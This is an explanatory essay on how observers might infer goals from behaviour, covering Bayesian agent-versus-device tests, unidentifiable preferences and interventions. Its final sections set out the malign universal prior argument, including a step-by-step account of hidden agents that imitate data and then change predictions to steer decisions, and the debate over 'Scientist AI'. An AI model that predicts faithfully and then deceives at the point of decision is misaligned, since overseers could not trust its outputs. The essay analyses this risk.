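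In the straight corridor, the agent explanation wins only if there are fewer than 26 goals. In the staircase, it wins with as many as 285. More steps help it, but slowly. With 1,000 goals, the triangle would have to go straight for 75 steps before the agent explanation won. The last row changes the devices instead of the goals. If a device reacts to its exact position, every cell is a new context in which all four moves have probability 1/4, so earlier steps don't help predict the next one. The agent explanation then wins even with 1,000 goals. As with the dial, the answer depends on two distributions, and here the observer chooses both.

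An observer can sometimes recognise an agent even when it could have many different goals. If 50 of the 1,000 goals lay farther along the same corridor, they would all predict the same ten steps, and the total for agents would be 50/11,000, or 1/220. This is higher than the figure for the device in the straight corridor, so the observer would conclude that the triangle is an agent without knowing which of the 50 goals it has.

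### Who lists the goals?

Critics correctly point out that the experiments work because someone picked four sensible goals by hand. The corridor shows how much their success depends on that choice. An observer who didn't know what the system might want could not have drawn up such a short list.

It is also unclear how to count goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or later. They see no general way to tell a goal from a slightly more specific one. In the straight corridor, this alone can reverse the result. If the observer splits each of the other three balloons into ten more specific goals, there are 31 goals in all. The agent's likelihood is then 1/341, and the comparison favours the device. Barnes's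 list of God's reasons had the same weakness.

Goal-directedness is the degree to which pursuit of a goal explains or predicts a system's behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure it objectively. A measurement would show only how well a formal model fits the system. Orseau and colleagues would probably not object, since their probability is relative to an observer. The conclusion is more of a problem for anyone who hopes to use their method to find out whether a system really contains a goal.

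Drawing goals at random avoids choosing them one by one. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that the 2018 method was tested only in small gridworlds, and propose comparing two ways of generating a policy π:

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{pick a random reward function, then a nearly optimal policy})}{P(\pi \mid \text{pick a random policy})}$$

This is the same kind of Bayes factor as the one for the dial, with policies in place of settings. A policy scores highly if many goals would lead to it. In a variant of this test, most rewards are close to zero, so a good policy has to plan further ahead.

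Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions, and trained a classifier to tell policies that solved a world from random ones. The best clue was whether a policy stayed where it was, which goal-directed policies tended not to do. Generating worlds this way is a reasonable alternative to a hand-made list, but it still requires a goal prior, in the form of a distribution over reward functions. A random policy is also a weaker rival explanation than a device that simply reacts. Random policies very rarely follow a wall, for example, so a goal can predict wall-following better than a random policy does without predicting it better than a simple reaction would.

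Another way to avoid picking goals is to use a universal prior that covers every goal a computer program can express, as Orseau and colleagues suggest. Critics worry that this prior includes trivial goals. A goal that rewards every situation equally makes every action a best action, so it seems to fit any behaviour perfectly. It also has a very short description and therefore a high prior.

The formula handles this objection better than the critics allow. An agent with no preference among four best actions takes each of them with probability 1/4, so the trivial goal gives the ten steps in the corridor a likelihood of

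$$\frac{1}{11} \times \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{10} \approx \frac{1}{11{,}500{,}000}$$

The goal of reaching the red balloon gives the observed steps a probability of 1/11. With each step, the trivial goal loses another two bits relative to the balloon goal. If the trivial goal's description were 20 bits shorter, the two goals would be equally probable after ten steps, and the balloon goal would be more probable after that. Nearly trivial goals, such as staying out of one particular cell, also become relatively less probable whenever the triangle is more selective than the goal requires. The objection is stronger for random motion, which a trivial goal predicts about as well as anything can. Part of the probability of an agent would then come from an agent that wants nothing in particular.

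### The interpreter among the devices

Devices can have a universal prior too, covering every computable rule. But one of these rules is a program that reads the description of a goal, works out the best actions and takes them. Orseau and colleagues call this program an interpreter for agents. Any agent can then be described as a device, by giving the interpreter followed by the agent's goal.

Suppose the interpreter is c bits long and the goals have a universal prior as well. Every agent then has a copy among the devices with 2⁻ᶜ times its weight, so

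$$M_{\text{device}} \geq 2^{-c} M_{\text{agent}}$$

The Bayes factor for an agent can therefore never exceed 2ᶜ, however long the observer watches. With a 10-bit interpreter, the limit would be 1,024 to 1. A realistic interpreter would be much longer, which would raise the limit, but its length depends on the chosen computer.

Devices can also pass for agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes systems by the goals and beliefs that would make their behaviour ideal. It finds that every deterministic policy is the only ideal policy for some goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves this by constructing an imaginary world where the system has a 3/4 chance of success at every step as long as it follows the policy exactly, but can never succeed again after a single departure. In such a world, a falling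 stone could count as wanting to follow a parabola and believing that it could never succeed again if it left that path.

They call the result a kind of "no-go theorem" and name the 2018 method as one that it challenges. If every deterministic system is ideal for some goal, the existence of a suitable goal cannot separate agents from everything else. But the theorem doesn't address how probable these goals are. The stone's goal has to include the rule for its path, so its description should be at least roughly as long as that of the device, plus a few bits for "want to do this". A prior that penalizes length can therefore still give the device a higher probability. The margin is narrow, though, because the agent's disadvantage is never much more than those few bits and a small penalty for learning the error rate.

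McGregor and colleagues also grant that their framework cannot yet rank one attribution above another, and they doubt that real agents can often be usefully explained as believing that they must act exactly as they do. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) also drops the comparison of predictions and instead counts a system as an agent if its physical workings are consistent with those of a rational agent with beliefs and goals. This allows many interpretations at once, but anyone who wants a probability still has to weigh them against each other.

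### Charging for time

Orseau and colleagues respond to the interpreter with a speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. In a version by Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, the weight of a program p that produces the output x in t(p, x) steps is

$$\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

where |p| is the program's length in bits. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. Planning can take a long time. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways to make ten moves, so an interpreter that tried them all would lose about 20 bits. A better planner would lose fewer. The interpreter is still among the devices, but it is no longer such a cheap way to imitate an agent.

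Penalising devices for their computation time could make everything look like an agent, because the observer doesn't penalise agents for the time needed to work out their best actions. A slow device would become more probable if the observer described it as an agent whose goal is to do what the device does. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty on goals, for example by giving a goal of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). A 20-bit goal would then have a weight of about one in a trillion instead of one in a million.

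Critics call this ad hoc, and complain that it penalizes ordinary goals along with contrived ones. There is a precedent for the number two, though. Filan and colleagues prove that the original speed prior, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is equivalent up to a constant factor to giving each program a weight of

$$\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

If the devices have this prior, doubling the penalty on goals only means that the lengths of goals and programs are penalised equally, and agents' planning still goes unpenalised. If the devices have the version by Filan and colleagues, doubling does add an extra penalty, but this cancels the penalty on running time only when the goal's length in bits equals the base-2 logarithm of the device's running time. For a 20-bit goal, the device would have to take about a million steps. Nothing makes the two numbers equal, so the critics are largely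 right.

If the prior also penalised agents for time spent planning, an interpreter would receive about the same time penalty as the agent it imitates, and the old limit on the Bayes factor would return in a slightly looser form. The distinction between agents and devices thus seems to need an observer who finds planning easy. People may find it easy when they predict other people, since they can ask themselves what they would do in the other person's place. An observer without that ability would have less reason to treat agents separately.

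None of this affected the results in the grid, where Orseau and colleagues used 24 contexts and four balloons. Speed priors would also be hard to use in practice. Filan and colleagues show that neither Schmidhuber's version nor their own can be computed in polynomial time, though Schmidhuber's can be computed in exponential time and theirs in doubly exponential time.

### Poor players and random errors

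Another criticism is that the method doesn't distinguish having a goal from being good at achieving it. An average chess player wants to win, even against a program that will certainly beat them. The method allows for errors, but it treats every wrong move as equally probable, while a weak player's errors are usually plausible moves that overlook something.

Suppose a player chooses the second-best of 30 legal moves ten times in a row. The method counts every move as an error, so it gives the sequence a likelihood of 1/11 × (1/29)¹⁰ if the player is an agent. That is about an eighth of the sequence's likelihood if the player chose at random, even though a random player would almost never produce it. This objection to the method is sound, and it matters most for systems that pursue a goal without much skill.

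MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace random errors with graded ones. For a single decision, they assume that the probability of an action d in a situation s is

$$\pi(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, E[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, E[U \mid d', s]}}$$

where E[U | d, s] is the expected value of the action for the goal and β measures competence. If β is 0, the agent acts at random. As β grows, good actions become more probable, and a nearly best action is always more probable than a blunder. They choose the β that predicts the behaviour best and subtract the score of random guessing. A mouse that always turns toward the cheese when it could have gone left or right scores ln 2, or 0.69. One that does so 80 percent of the time scores 0.19.

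This gives credit to a weak player whose moves are better than chance, and a score of zero to random behaviour and to any goal that the system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard object that if there is no cheese in the maze, wandering about is indistinguishable from looking for it optimally. That is true, but zero is the right score there, because the mouse's movements are no evidence either way.

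The measure still depends on which variables the observer thinks to examine. If the goal can concern the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because the goal can be to take exactly those actions, just as the stone could be assigned the goal of following its parabola. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about other things, such as the mouse's position, and mention penalizing complicated goals as an alternative. When the goal is unknown, they use the best-fitting goal instead of averaging over a list, so adding goals can never lower the score, even if there are 1,000 of them in the corridor example.

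The measure compares pursuing a goal only with acting at random. A thermostat that always heats when the room is too cold gets the highest score for having the right temperature as its goal, because the measure doesn't include the rule "heat when cold" as an alternative explanation.

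## Can simplicity tell an agent's goals from its mistakes?

Observers can usually tell that a chess player who keeps losing still wants to win, because they have some idea of how people make mistakes. The methods in the previous section also rely on assumptions about mistakes. An observer without such assumptions has to infer both the goal and the mistakes from the same moves. An obvious proposal is to choose the combination of goal and mistakes with the shortest description.

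Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and a system learns by trial and error which policy earns the most of it. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave two reasons in 2000 for inferring the reward instead. The reward could help to model how people and animals learn, and engineers could use it to train a system to do the same task. Ng and Russell also thought that a reward often describes behaviour much more briefly than a policy does.

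We can't fully infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, even when that behaviour is perfect. Suppose one chess player only wants to win, while another also gets a bonus for gaining a queen but has to give the bonus back when the opponent captures the queen or the game ends. The bonuses add up to zero over any complete game, so the same moves are best for both players. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for a standard model of slightly random choice, that as long as the environment works the same way, the only reward changes that leave behaviour the same are additions of this kind and changes in situations that never arise. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) adds that no estimation method can distinguish such rewards, because they lead to exactly the same data. This ambiguity is fairly harmless because all the remaining rewards agree about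 which moves are good, but it is much worse when the player makes mistakes.

### Three accounts of a losing player

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person's policy into a reward and a planner. The reward R represents what the person wants. The planner p is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill and biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

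Suppose a simplified chess player has one winning move and one losing move in every position, and always chooses the losing one. At least three ways of separating the player's goals from its mistakes fit this behavior.

| What the player wants | How the player chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | Plays badly: always picks the move with the lower reward |
| To lose | Plays well: always picks the move with the higher reward |
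| Nothing: every move has a reward of zero | Follows a fixed rule that gives a move for each position |

Real weak players are less consistent. They usually capture a queen that the opponent has left unprotected, which someone skilled at losing would avoid, so "wants to lose and plays well" doesn't literally fit them. But a mirror image of the correct account always does. Take the planner that makes exactly the player's mistakes, and call it p. Then define a second planner, −p, that reverses the sign of any reward before doing what p would do. If the second planner gets the goal of losing, the two reversals cancel:

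$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Anyone who wants to help the player needs to know which account is right. They should offer lessons if it's the first, arrange more defeats if it's the second and do nothing if it's the third. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about unreliable rewards to conclude that no policy is safe for a helper who can't rule out any reward. For every policy, there is some reward under which it does at least half as much damage as the worst possible mistake.

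### Why the shortest description doesn't help

The proof takes any compatible split, including the sensible one, and uses it to build a degenerate split, which explains the behaviour simply by repeating it. Let K be description length. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so a program for the split becomes a program for the policy with a short addition:

$$K(\pi) \leq K(p, R) + c_1$$

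The policy can then become a planner that ignores its reward. Call this planner p_π, and give it a reward of zero. This takes another short addition:

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \leq K(\pi) + c_2 \leq K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

Suppose the sensible account of the player takes 600 bits, 100 for the goal and 500 for the mistakes, and each addition takes 10 bits. The account in which the player wants nothing then takes at most 620 bits, so a prior based on description length can favour the sensible account by a factor of at most 2²⁰, or about a million.

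The same construction works for a player who wants only to make the moves they actually make. The reward is one for each of those moves and zero for any other, and the planner picks the move with the highest immediate reward. The mirror image is even closer to the sensible account in description length, since it adds only two changes of sign. If those changes take three bits to describe, a description-length prior favours the sensible account by at most eight to one.

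Observing more games never changes these odds, because every compatible split gives the observed moves the same probability. The trivial goal became less probable with each step down the corridor only because the method fixed the planner in advance as one that chooses at random between equally good moves. Here the observer can also choose the planner, and so can pair the trivial goal with a rule that predicts every move.

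A penalty on running time doesn't remove the problem, because following the fixed rule takes hardly any longer than producing the policy directly. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That would exclude the simplest degenerate splits, but it would still allow one in which a player wants nothing and follows a fixed rule when playing white, but wants to make exactly the moves they make when playing black.

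### What the proof does not show

The proof limits how much longer the degenerate accounts can be than the sensible one. It does not show that they are shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann think they are, but they call this a conjecture and give three arguments for it:

- A sensible account has to contain the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.
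- People disagree about what is rational, and the same person may change their mind, so picking one account seems to take information that the behaviour does not contain.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to goals for a very long time, and nobody has found one.

These arguments are much weaker than the proof. The first shows that the sensible account is long, but people's behaviour contains the same biases, so any description of that behaviour is long too. The second would work if picking out the sensible account from the behaviour took many bits. But if that account is the shortest program for the behaviour, the phrase "the shortest program" is enough to identify it, however much people disagree. The third would apply equally to physics, where nobody has found a complete set of laws, yet few people conclude that the true laws must be longer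 than some degenerate alternative.

The proof also applies to physics. One can split the history of the universe into laws and a starting state, or into an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that happens. The second description can't be much longer than the first. Both describe the actual history equally well and differ only about what would have happened if the universe had started differently. Similarly, all the accounts of the chess player predict the same moves, so the proof is a problem only on the existence reading of "there is an agent".

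The result about the mirror image does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible account is the shortest of all, its mirror image is only a few bits longer, and no observation of behaviour can count further against the mirror image. Like other claims about description length, both results depend on the computer language, and they hold only if short programs can reverse a sign and run a planner.

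### More data of the same kind

Estimating a parameter usually works better. An estimate of how often a coin lands heads is typically off by about 5 percentage points after 100 tosses and 0.5 after 10,000. With enough tosses, almost any reasonable prior leads to nearly the same estimate.

Some parameters are exceptions, because the data depend only on a combination of them. For example, a current of 2 amps could come from a 12-volt battery and a resistance of 6 ohms, or from 24 volts and 12 ohms. More readings give a more precise estimate of the ratio, but they don't determine either number, and the prior alone determines how probable each pair is. Statisticians call such parameters unidentifiable. In this case, we can easily distinguish the two pairs by adding another 6 ohms to the circuit. The current falls to 1 amp with the first battery and to 1.33 amps with the second.

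The chess player's goal is unidentifiable in the same way, but no experiment comparable to adding a resistor would help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the player would do in every possible situation. A new experiment can only reveal part of this policy, and all the compatible splits produce the same policy.

### Assumptions about mistakes

The remaining option is to assume something about planners. The probability of a policy given a goal is an average over planners,

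$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

and without a prior over planners, P(p), it has no value. So a goal prior is not enough to infer what an agent wants from its behaviour.

Suppose 99 percent of chess players want to win, 1 percent want to lose, and those who want to lose always do. Someone loses 20 games in a row. If one in ten of the players who want to win plays badly enough to lose all 20 games, the probability that this player wants to win is 0.91. If only one in 10,000 plays that badly, the probability is 0.01. The games and the prior over goals are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the assumption about how well people play.

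The most common assumption is that people choose better actions more often, as in MacDermott and colleagues' formula. This fails when people repeatedly make the same mistake. Someone who intends to save money every month, but always spends it, would appear not to want savings. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who infer people's preferences together with particular biases, including short-sighted planning and giving too much weight to immediate rewards. This can work well if the list of biases is right.

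People may also still be learning, in which case their mistakes become rarer. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove that an observer can infer the reward in some such settings and that no method can guarantee this in others. Lasting biases are harder to identify. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), an observer who only watches cannot tell such a bias from a preference. If the bias depends on what a person already believes, as confirmation bias does, an observer can tell the two apart by using a series of interventions with zero reward. But this result also assumes a particular model of how the bias works.

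How much the observer has to assume is still in dispute. In the comments on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a critic says that a few ordinary facts rule out the absurd accounts. He picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, so he clearly didn't want to be stabbed. Armstrong replies that rejecting any one goal is easy, but that so many wrong goals remain that excluding them all would amount to writing out the right one by hand. The critic's example is good evidence only if people rarely do the opposite of what they want. Almost everyone would accept that assumption, and it makes the mirror-image account improbable, but Armstrong is right that telling a mild preference from a mild bias would take many more assumptions.

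### A rock in a pipe

An observer can also change the environment and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They contrast agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe.

Suppose the pipe is 10 centimetres wide and the rock could have been any of 100 sizes, only one of which stops the water. The rock's size is then 100 times as probable if an agent chose it to block the pipe as if it was an accident. Someone then widens the pipe to 12 centimetres, but the rock stays the same size, leaving about 31 percent of the pipe open. If an agent that wanted to block the pipe would fail to adapt only one time in 100, the combined Bayes factor falls to 1. If the rock also stays the same size after a second, independent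 change, the factor falls to 1/100.

Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' method uses only a system's actual behavior, so it might classify the rock as an agent. The objection is fair if the pipe never changes. But an observer who deliberately varied the pipe's width could include the results in the same Bayesian calculation, so the two approaches are compatible.

Their main example is a mouse on an icy floor, with one square to its left and one to its right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

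0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Moving the cheese so that it is usually on the left reverses these numbers, and a mouse that wants cheese will learn to go left. A mouse that simply likes going right will not.

The method can also distinguish a goal from a means to it. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side, the mouse adapts by choosing the opposite direction. But if the experimenters give the mouse cheese wherever it goes, it stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

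### What intervention leaves open

The same kind of experiment is possible with the simplified chess player. Suppose the players care about a prize for winning and not about the checkmate itself, and the organizers then announce that the prize will go to whoever gets checkmated.

| Account of the player | Prize for winning | Prize for getting checkmated |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the prize and always picks the worse move | Gets checkmated | Checkmates the opponent |
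| Wants to avoid the prize and always picks the better move | Gets checkmated | Checkmates the opponent |
| Wants nothing and makes the same moves under either rule | Gets checkmated | Gets checkmated |
| Wants nothing and follows a rule with separate moves for each case | Gets checkmated | Checkmates the opponent |

The experiment separates the third account from the other three by showing whether the player's moves depend on the prize, but it can't show whether the player wants the prize or wants to avoid it. Kenton and colleagues resolve this by assuming that agents always choose the best policy for their goals. Under that assumption, the player wants to avoid the prize, but without it, the player might instead want the prize and choose its moves badly. The experiment doesn't rule out the last account either, although that account's rule has to cover more cases each time the organizers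 try something new.

A system that fails to adapt may be an agent that didn't notice the change. The mouse needs many trials to learn that the cheese has moved, and Kenton and colleagues require interventions that the agent knows about and has time to respond to. But an observer who doesn't yet know whether there is an agent may find it hard to tell whether these conditions hold.

The result also depends on what we count as part of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the new heater, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction between a training process and the fixed policy it produces, which is generally not an agent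 by their definition. Likewise, someone may have chosen the rock to block the pipe and then left. The rock won't grow if the pipe gets wider, but we can't infer from this whether anyone chose it.

The result also depends on which variables the observer includes. If they include a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer, and the accuracy of its readings, the method identifies the blueprint as a decision and accuracy as the goal. If they leave out accuracy, it identifies the thermometer itself as the goal. The method also treats a person and a robot with exactly the same goal as a single agent.

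Interventions on the agent itself are harder to interpret. Armstrong imagines a system that always presses one button until an outsider presses a button marked X, and then always presses a different one. Pressing X may have forced the system to act against its goal, freed it to pursue the goal it always had, or given it a new goal. All three descriptions fit even if, as Armstrong supposes, we know the complete algorithm and can predict every response to X.

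Nobody can carry out the experiment for the constants of nature, because it would require changing which constants permit life, letting the supposed designer know, and seeing whether different constants result.

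## What happens when the prior covers every computer program?

Somebody had to list the four balloons in the grid and the 20 goals at the dial. The universal prior needs no such list because it covers every computer program. It gives shorter programs more weight. To predict the next bit of a sequence, one discards every program whose output disagrees with the bits so far. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then the share of the remaining weight on programs that output 1 next.

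This method guarantees a limit on the number of bad predictions. Suppose that some program of K bits produces the whole sequence. That program alone has a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so the predictor must give the sequence at least that much probability, however long it is. Each time the predictor gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half. This can happen at most K times. If the program has 1,000 bits, the predictor makes at most 1,000 bad predictions, even if the sequence never ends.

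But under the guarantee, the bad predictions can come at any time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that agents inside the programs might choose when they come. The guarantee also assumes that some program produces the sequence, which can be false if the sequence comes from an agent as sophisticated as the predictor.

### Agents nobody put there

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) restates Christiano's argument using the example of predicting what a person will type next. One program that does this simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from the beginning and then picks out the typing. A third simulates a completely different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and copy out what the person types.

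The inhabitants would need a reason to do this, which the argument supplies in several steps:

1. Some very short programs simulate worlds with simple laws, and the universal prior does not penalize them for running an extremely long time.
2. Agents with goals evolve in some of these worlds and gradually gain control of them.
3. They discover that their world has simple laws, so it has a large weight in the universal prior. Anyone who uses that prior to make decisions is partly relying on what happens in their world.
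4. They find a place in their world that the program might be reading as its output, and put a copy of somebody else's data there. The program's predictions are correct, so it keeps its weight.
5. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they change the output to get the decision they want.

Xu calls the prior malign because part of its predictions would serve such agents. In his example with humans as the agents, a program simulates our universe and, starting in 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could control its output by moving iron. The program is too long to have much weight, but people could look for shorter ones whose output depends on something else they control.

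### Counting the bits

To estimate the length of a program with agents in it, Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. In contests to write it in as little code as possible, programmers have needed 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the lowest figure because the agents can concentrate on predictors that use a computer on which their world has a short description. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule about which cell to read and when, which makes 16 bytes, or 128 bits. He thinks anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes is reasonable.

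The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Xu guesses that an eight-by-eight square of cells could hold a pattern that eventually leads to intelligent life, but nobody has found one. But a larger pattern need not require a much longer program, since a short program could fill an enormous grid with the digits of π.

The inhabitants also have to decide to carry out the plan. In the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano suggests they could do so with a probability of only 1 percent and spend the rest of their effort on other things. This divides the program's weight by 100, equivalent to adding about 7 bits. The table compares these figures with the rough estimates of the critic he was answering.

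| What the program's weight has to cover | Xu and Christiano | The critic |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting pattern of a world with agents | 112 bits | 18 bits |
| Output that the agents can find and control | 16 bits | 58 bits |
| The agents' decision to imitate the data and then deceive | 7 bits | 20 bits |
| Total | 135 bits | 96 bits |

The critic's 58 bits are the sum of 18 bits for the output not having started before the agents evolved and 40 bits for the agents correctly guessing where the output is. He later reduced the 40 bits to 25.

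Xu treats his 16 bytes as negligible because, he says, a program that predicts the right data must contain at least a megabyte of information about the situation, including that somebody is using the universal prior, on a particular computer, to make an important decision. But relative weights depend on the absolute difference in length, so 16 extra bytes, or 128 bits, divide a program's weight by about 3 × 10³⁸ whether the rest of it takes a kilobyte or a megabyte. The agents' program can compete only if it saves at least that many bits elsewhere.

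Xu identifies two ways for the agents to save bits. They can ignore universes that use an unfavourable computer for the prior, which he thinks leaves between one in a million and one in a billion of them. They can also ignore unimportant decisions, leaving perhaps one in a thousand. Together these save 30 to 40 bits, well short of 135.

A much larger saving could come from the location of the data. Suppose the sequence comes from a camera on Earth. The direct hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and reads the camera, so it must specify where and when the camera is. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres and is about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Specifying one cubic metre takes 268 bits and one second takes 59, or 327 in total. The program must also describe how the camera encodes its pictures.

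The agents have fewer places to choose from because they are only interested in those where somebody uses the universal prior for an important decision. If a universe like ours contains a million of these, choosing one takes 20 bits. (The agents must also choose our universe from all those they could simulate. If they favour simple laws as much as the prior does, this takes about as many bits as the direct program uses to describe our laws, so the comparison is unaffected.) Their program then needs 155 bits by Xu and Christiano's figures and 116 by the critic's, both far below 327. On these assumptions, the agents would control almost the entire prediction.

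The critic replies that a program could search the simulated universes for important decisions itself, without relying on agents. He thinks the instructions for this might take about 30 bits, compared with 96 for the agents. Christiano answers that it should be even easier to search for signals that agents have deliberately made conspicuous. The critic's first guess was that the instructions for these two searches differ in length by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

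Nobody has written either search program, and the critic's 30 bits is less than the 48 that Xu allows for the rules of the Game of Life alone. A different choice of computer could easily reverse the order. The calculation still shows that the obvious physical hypothesis can be surprisingly long, because it has to pick out one camera in a vast universe. Many kinds of program could therefore be shorter, and some of them may contain agents.

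### Could the agents control the output?

The critic also doubts that the agents could find out what the program outputs. In the usual model of a computer, a program does its work on some tapes and writes its results on another tape, which it never reads. The agents' whole world is on the work tapes, so nothing they observe can depend on the output tape. He imagines 80 instructions that could each write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing, which makes 3⁸⁰ possible output rules. The agents can't rule out any of them, however clever they are.

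Christiano agrees that the agents would never learn whether they had succeeded. But they could send the same message in many ways at once, for instance by building a quadrillion cameras, arranging matter in clumps the size of stars or controlling the results of experiments at record energies. Very few output rules would read any of these, but he argues that even fewer would read one ordinary camera on Earth. The direct hypothesis also needs an output rule that happens to read its data, so this is the right comparison. The critic's objection therefore lowers the probability of the agents' program, but not below that of the direct hypothesis.

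Agents in different worlds would presumably want different things, so their influence might cancel out. Xu replies that the simplest world with agents could easily have more weight than all the others together. Even if the agents did cancel out, they would still do damage. Suppose that programs with agents have 60 percent of the weight and are evenly divided about the next bit, while the remaining programs give a 1 a probability of 0.99. The prediction is then

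0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.696

Nobody has pushed the prediction in a particular direction, but it has lost most of its value.

A speed prior, which gives slow programs less weight, might help because the agents have to evolve, take over their world and simulate others before they can influence anything. If a program runs for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and its weight is divided by that number, it loses 332 bits. However, a program that simulates our universe up to the present loses a similar amount. The speed prior would mainly favor programs that simulate no universe and predict the camera's next pictures from patterns in its earlier ones.

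*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the argument works only if understanding a predictor well enough to manipulate it takes the agents less computing power than using it. A commenter answers that such gaps are very common, because methods of solving the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency. That makes a gap plausible, but the agents would still need to know a lot about a particular decision in somebody else's universe, and nobody has shown how much computing power they would need to learn it.

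### Ten extra bits

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reach a more reassuring conclusion about hidden goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It would consider many theories at once and give more weight to short ones that fit the data well. Citing Christiano, they ask whether one of these theories could contain a hidden agent, and they give two reasons to doubt it.

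Their first reason is that a goal takes extra bits to describe. Ten bits of instructions for an agent would divide a theory's prior by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and elaborate behaviour would probably need many more. The other reason is that the system has limited computing power. If a theory used some of it to plan how to take over the world, less would be left for predicting the data, so the predictions would get worse.

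The first reason depends on the agent being an addition to a theory that already works. Suppose a theory of the weather with no hidden agent takes 5,000 bits, and a version with a hidden agent, which forecasts correctly until a certain date, takes 5,100. The second version gets only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ as much weight, as Bengio and colleagues say. But the program in Christiano's argument contains only the laws of another world. Running those laws produces everything else, including the agents and their knowledge of our weather. Because the program includes neither a theory of the weather nor an instruction to deceive anyone, it is not a longer version of the first theory and could be shorter.

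Xu gives the same answer to the objection that a program which predicts correctly and then switches to deception must be longer than one which never switches. The agents decide when to deceive, so the program doesn't have to specify it. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page and contain nothing about sacrificing a queen, yet good players sometimes do it.

The argument from computing power is much better. A neural network with a fixed amount of computing power could not run another universe for billions of years. Bengio and colleagues also want their theories to consist of simple causal links, which leave less room for a simulated world than arbitrary programs do. But a preference for short descriptions would not provide this protection, which comes from restricting the theories and the computing power. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the threat needs more research.

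Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, traces the problem to the fact that the universal prior doesn't favor hypotheses in which the predictor runs on a computer inside the universe, which a real predictor knows to be true of itself. The direct program therefore has to specify the camera's location from scratch, while a person could just say "the camera connected to this computer". Wyeth thinks this lends the argument some credence, although he still has many reservations about it.

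### Why the predictor is missing from its own prior

Leaving the predictor out of its own hypotheses causes a second problem, even if there are no scheming agents. Calculating the exact prediction requires knowing which programs will eventually output another bit and which will run forever without doing so. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out in every case. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* lists this as one of two well-known problems with the approach. The other is its dependence on the choice of computer.

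One can also prove directly that the ideal predictor is not a program. Let P be any program that predicts sequences one bit at a time. Another program, D, can run P on the bits D has output so far and then output whichever bit P gives a lower probability, or 0 if the probabilities are equal. P never gives the next bit of D's output a probability above one half. But because D is a program, the ideal predictor would make only a limited number of bad predictions about its output, so P is not the ideal predictor.

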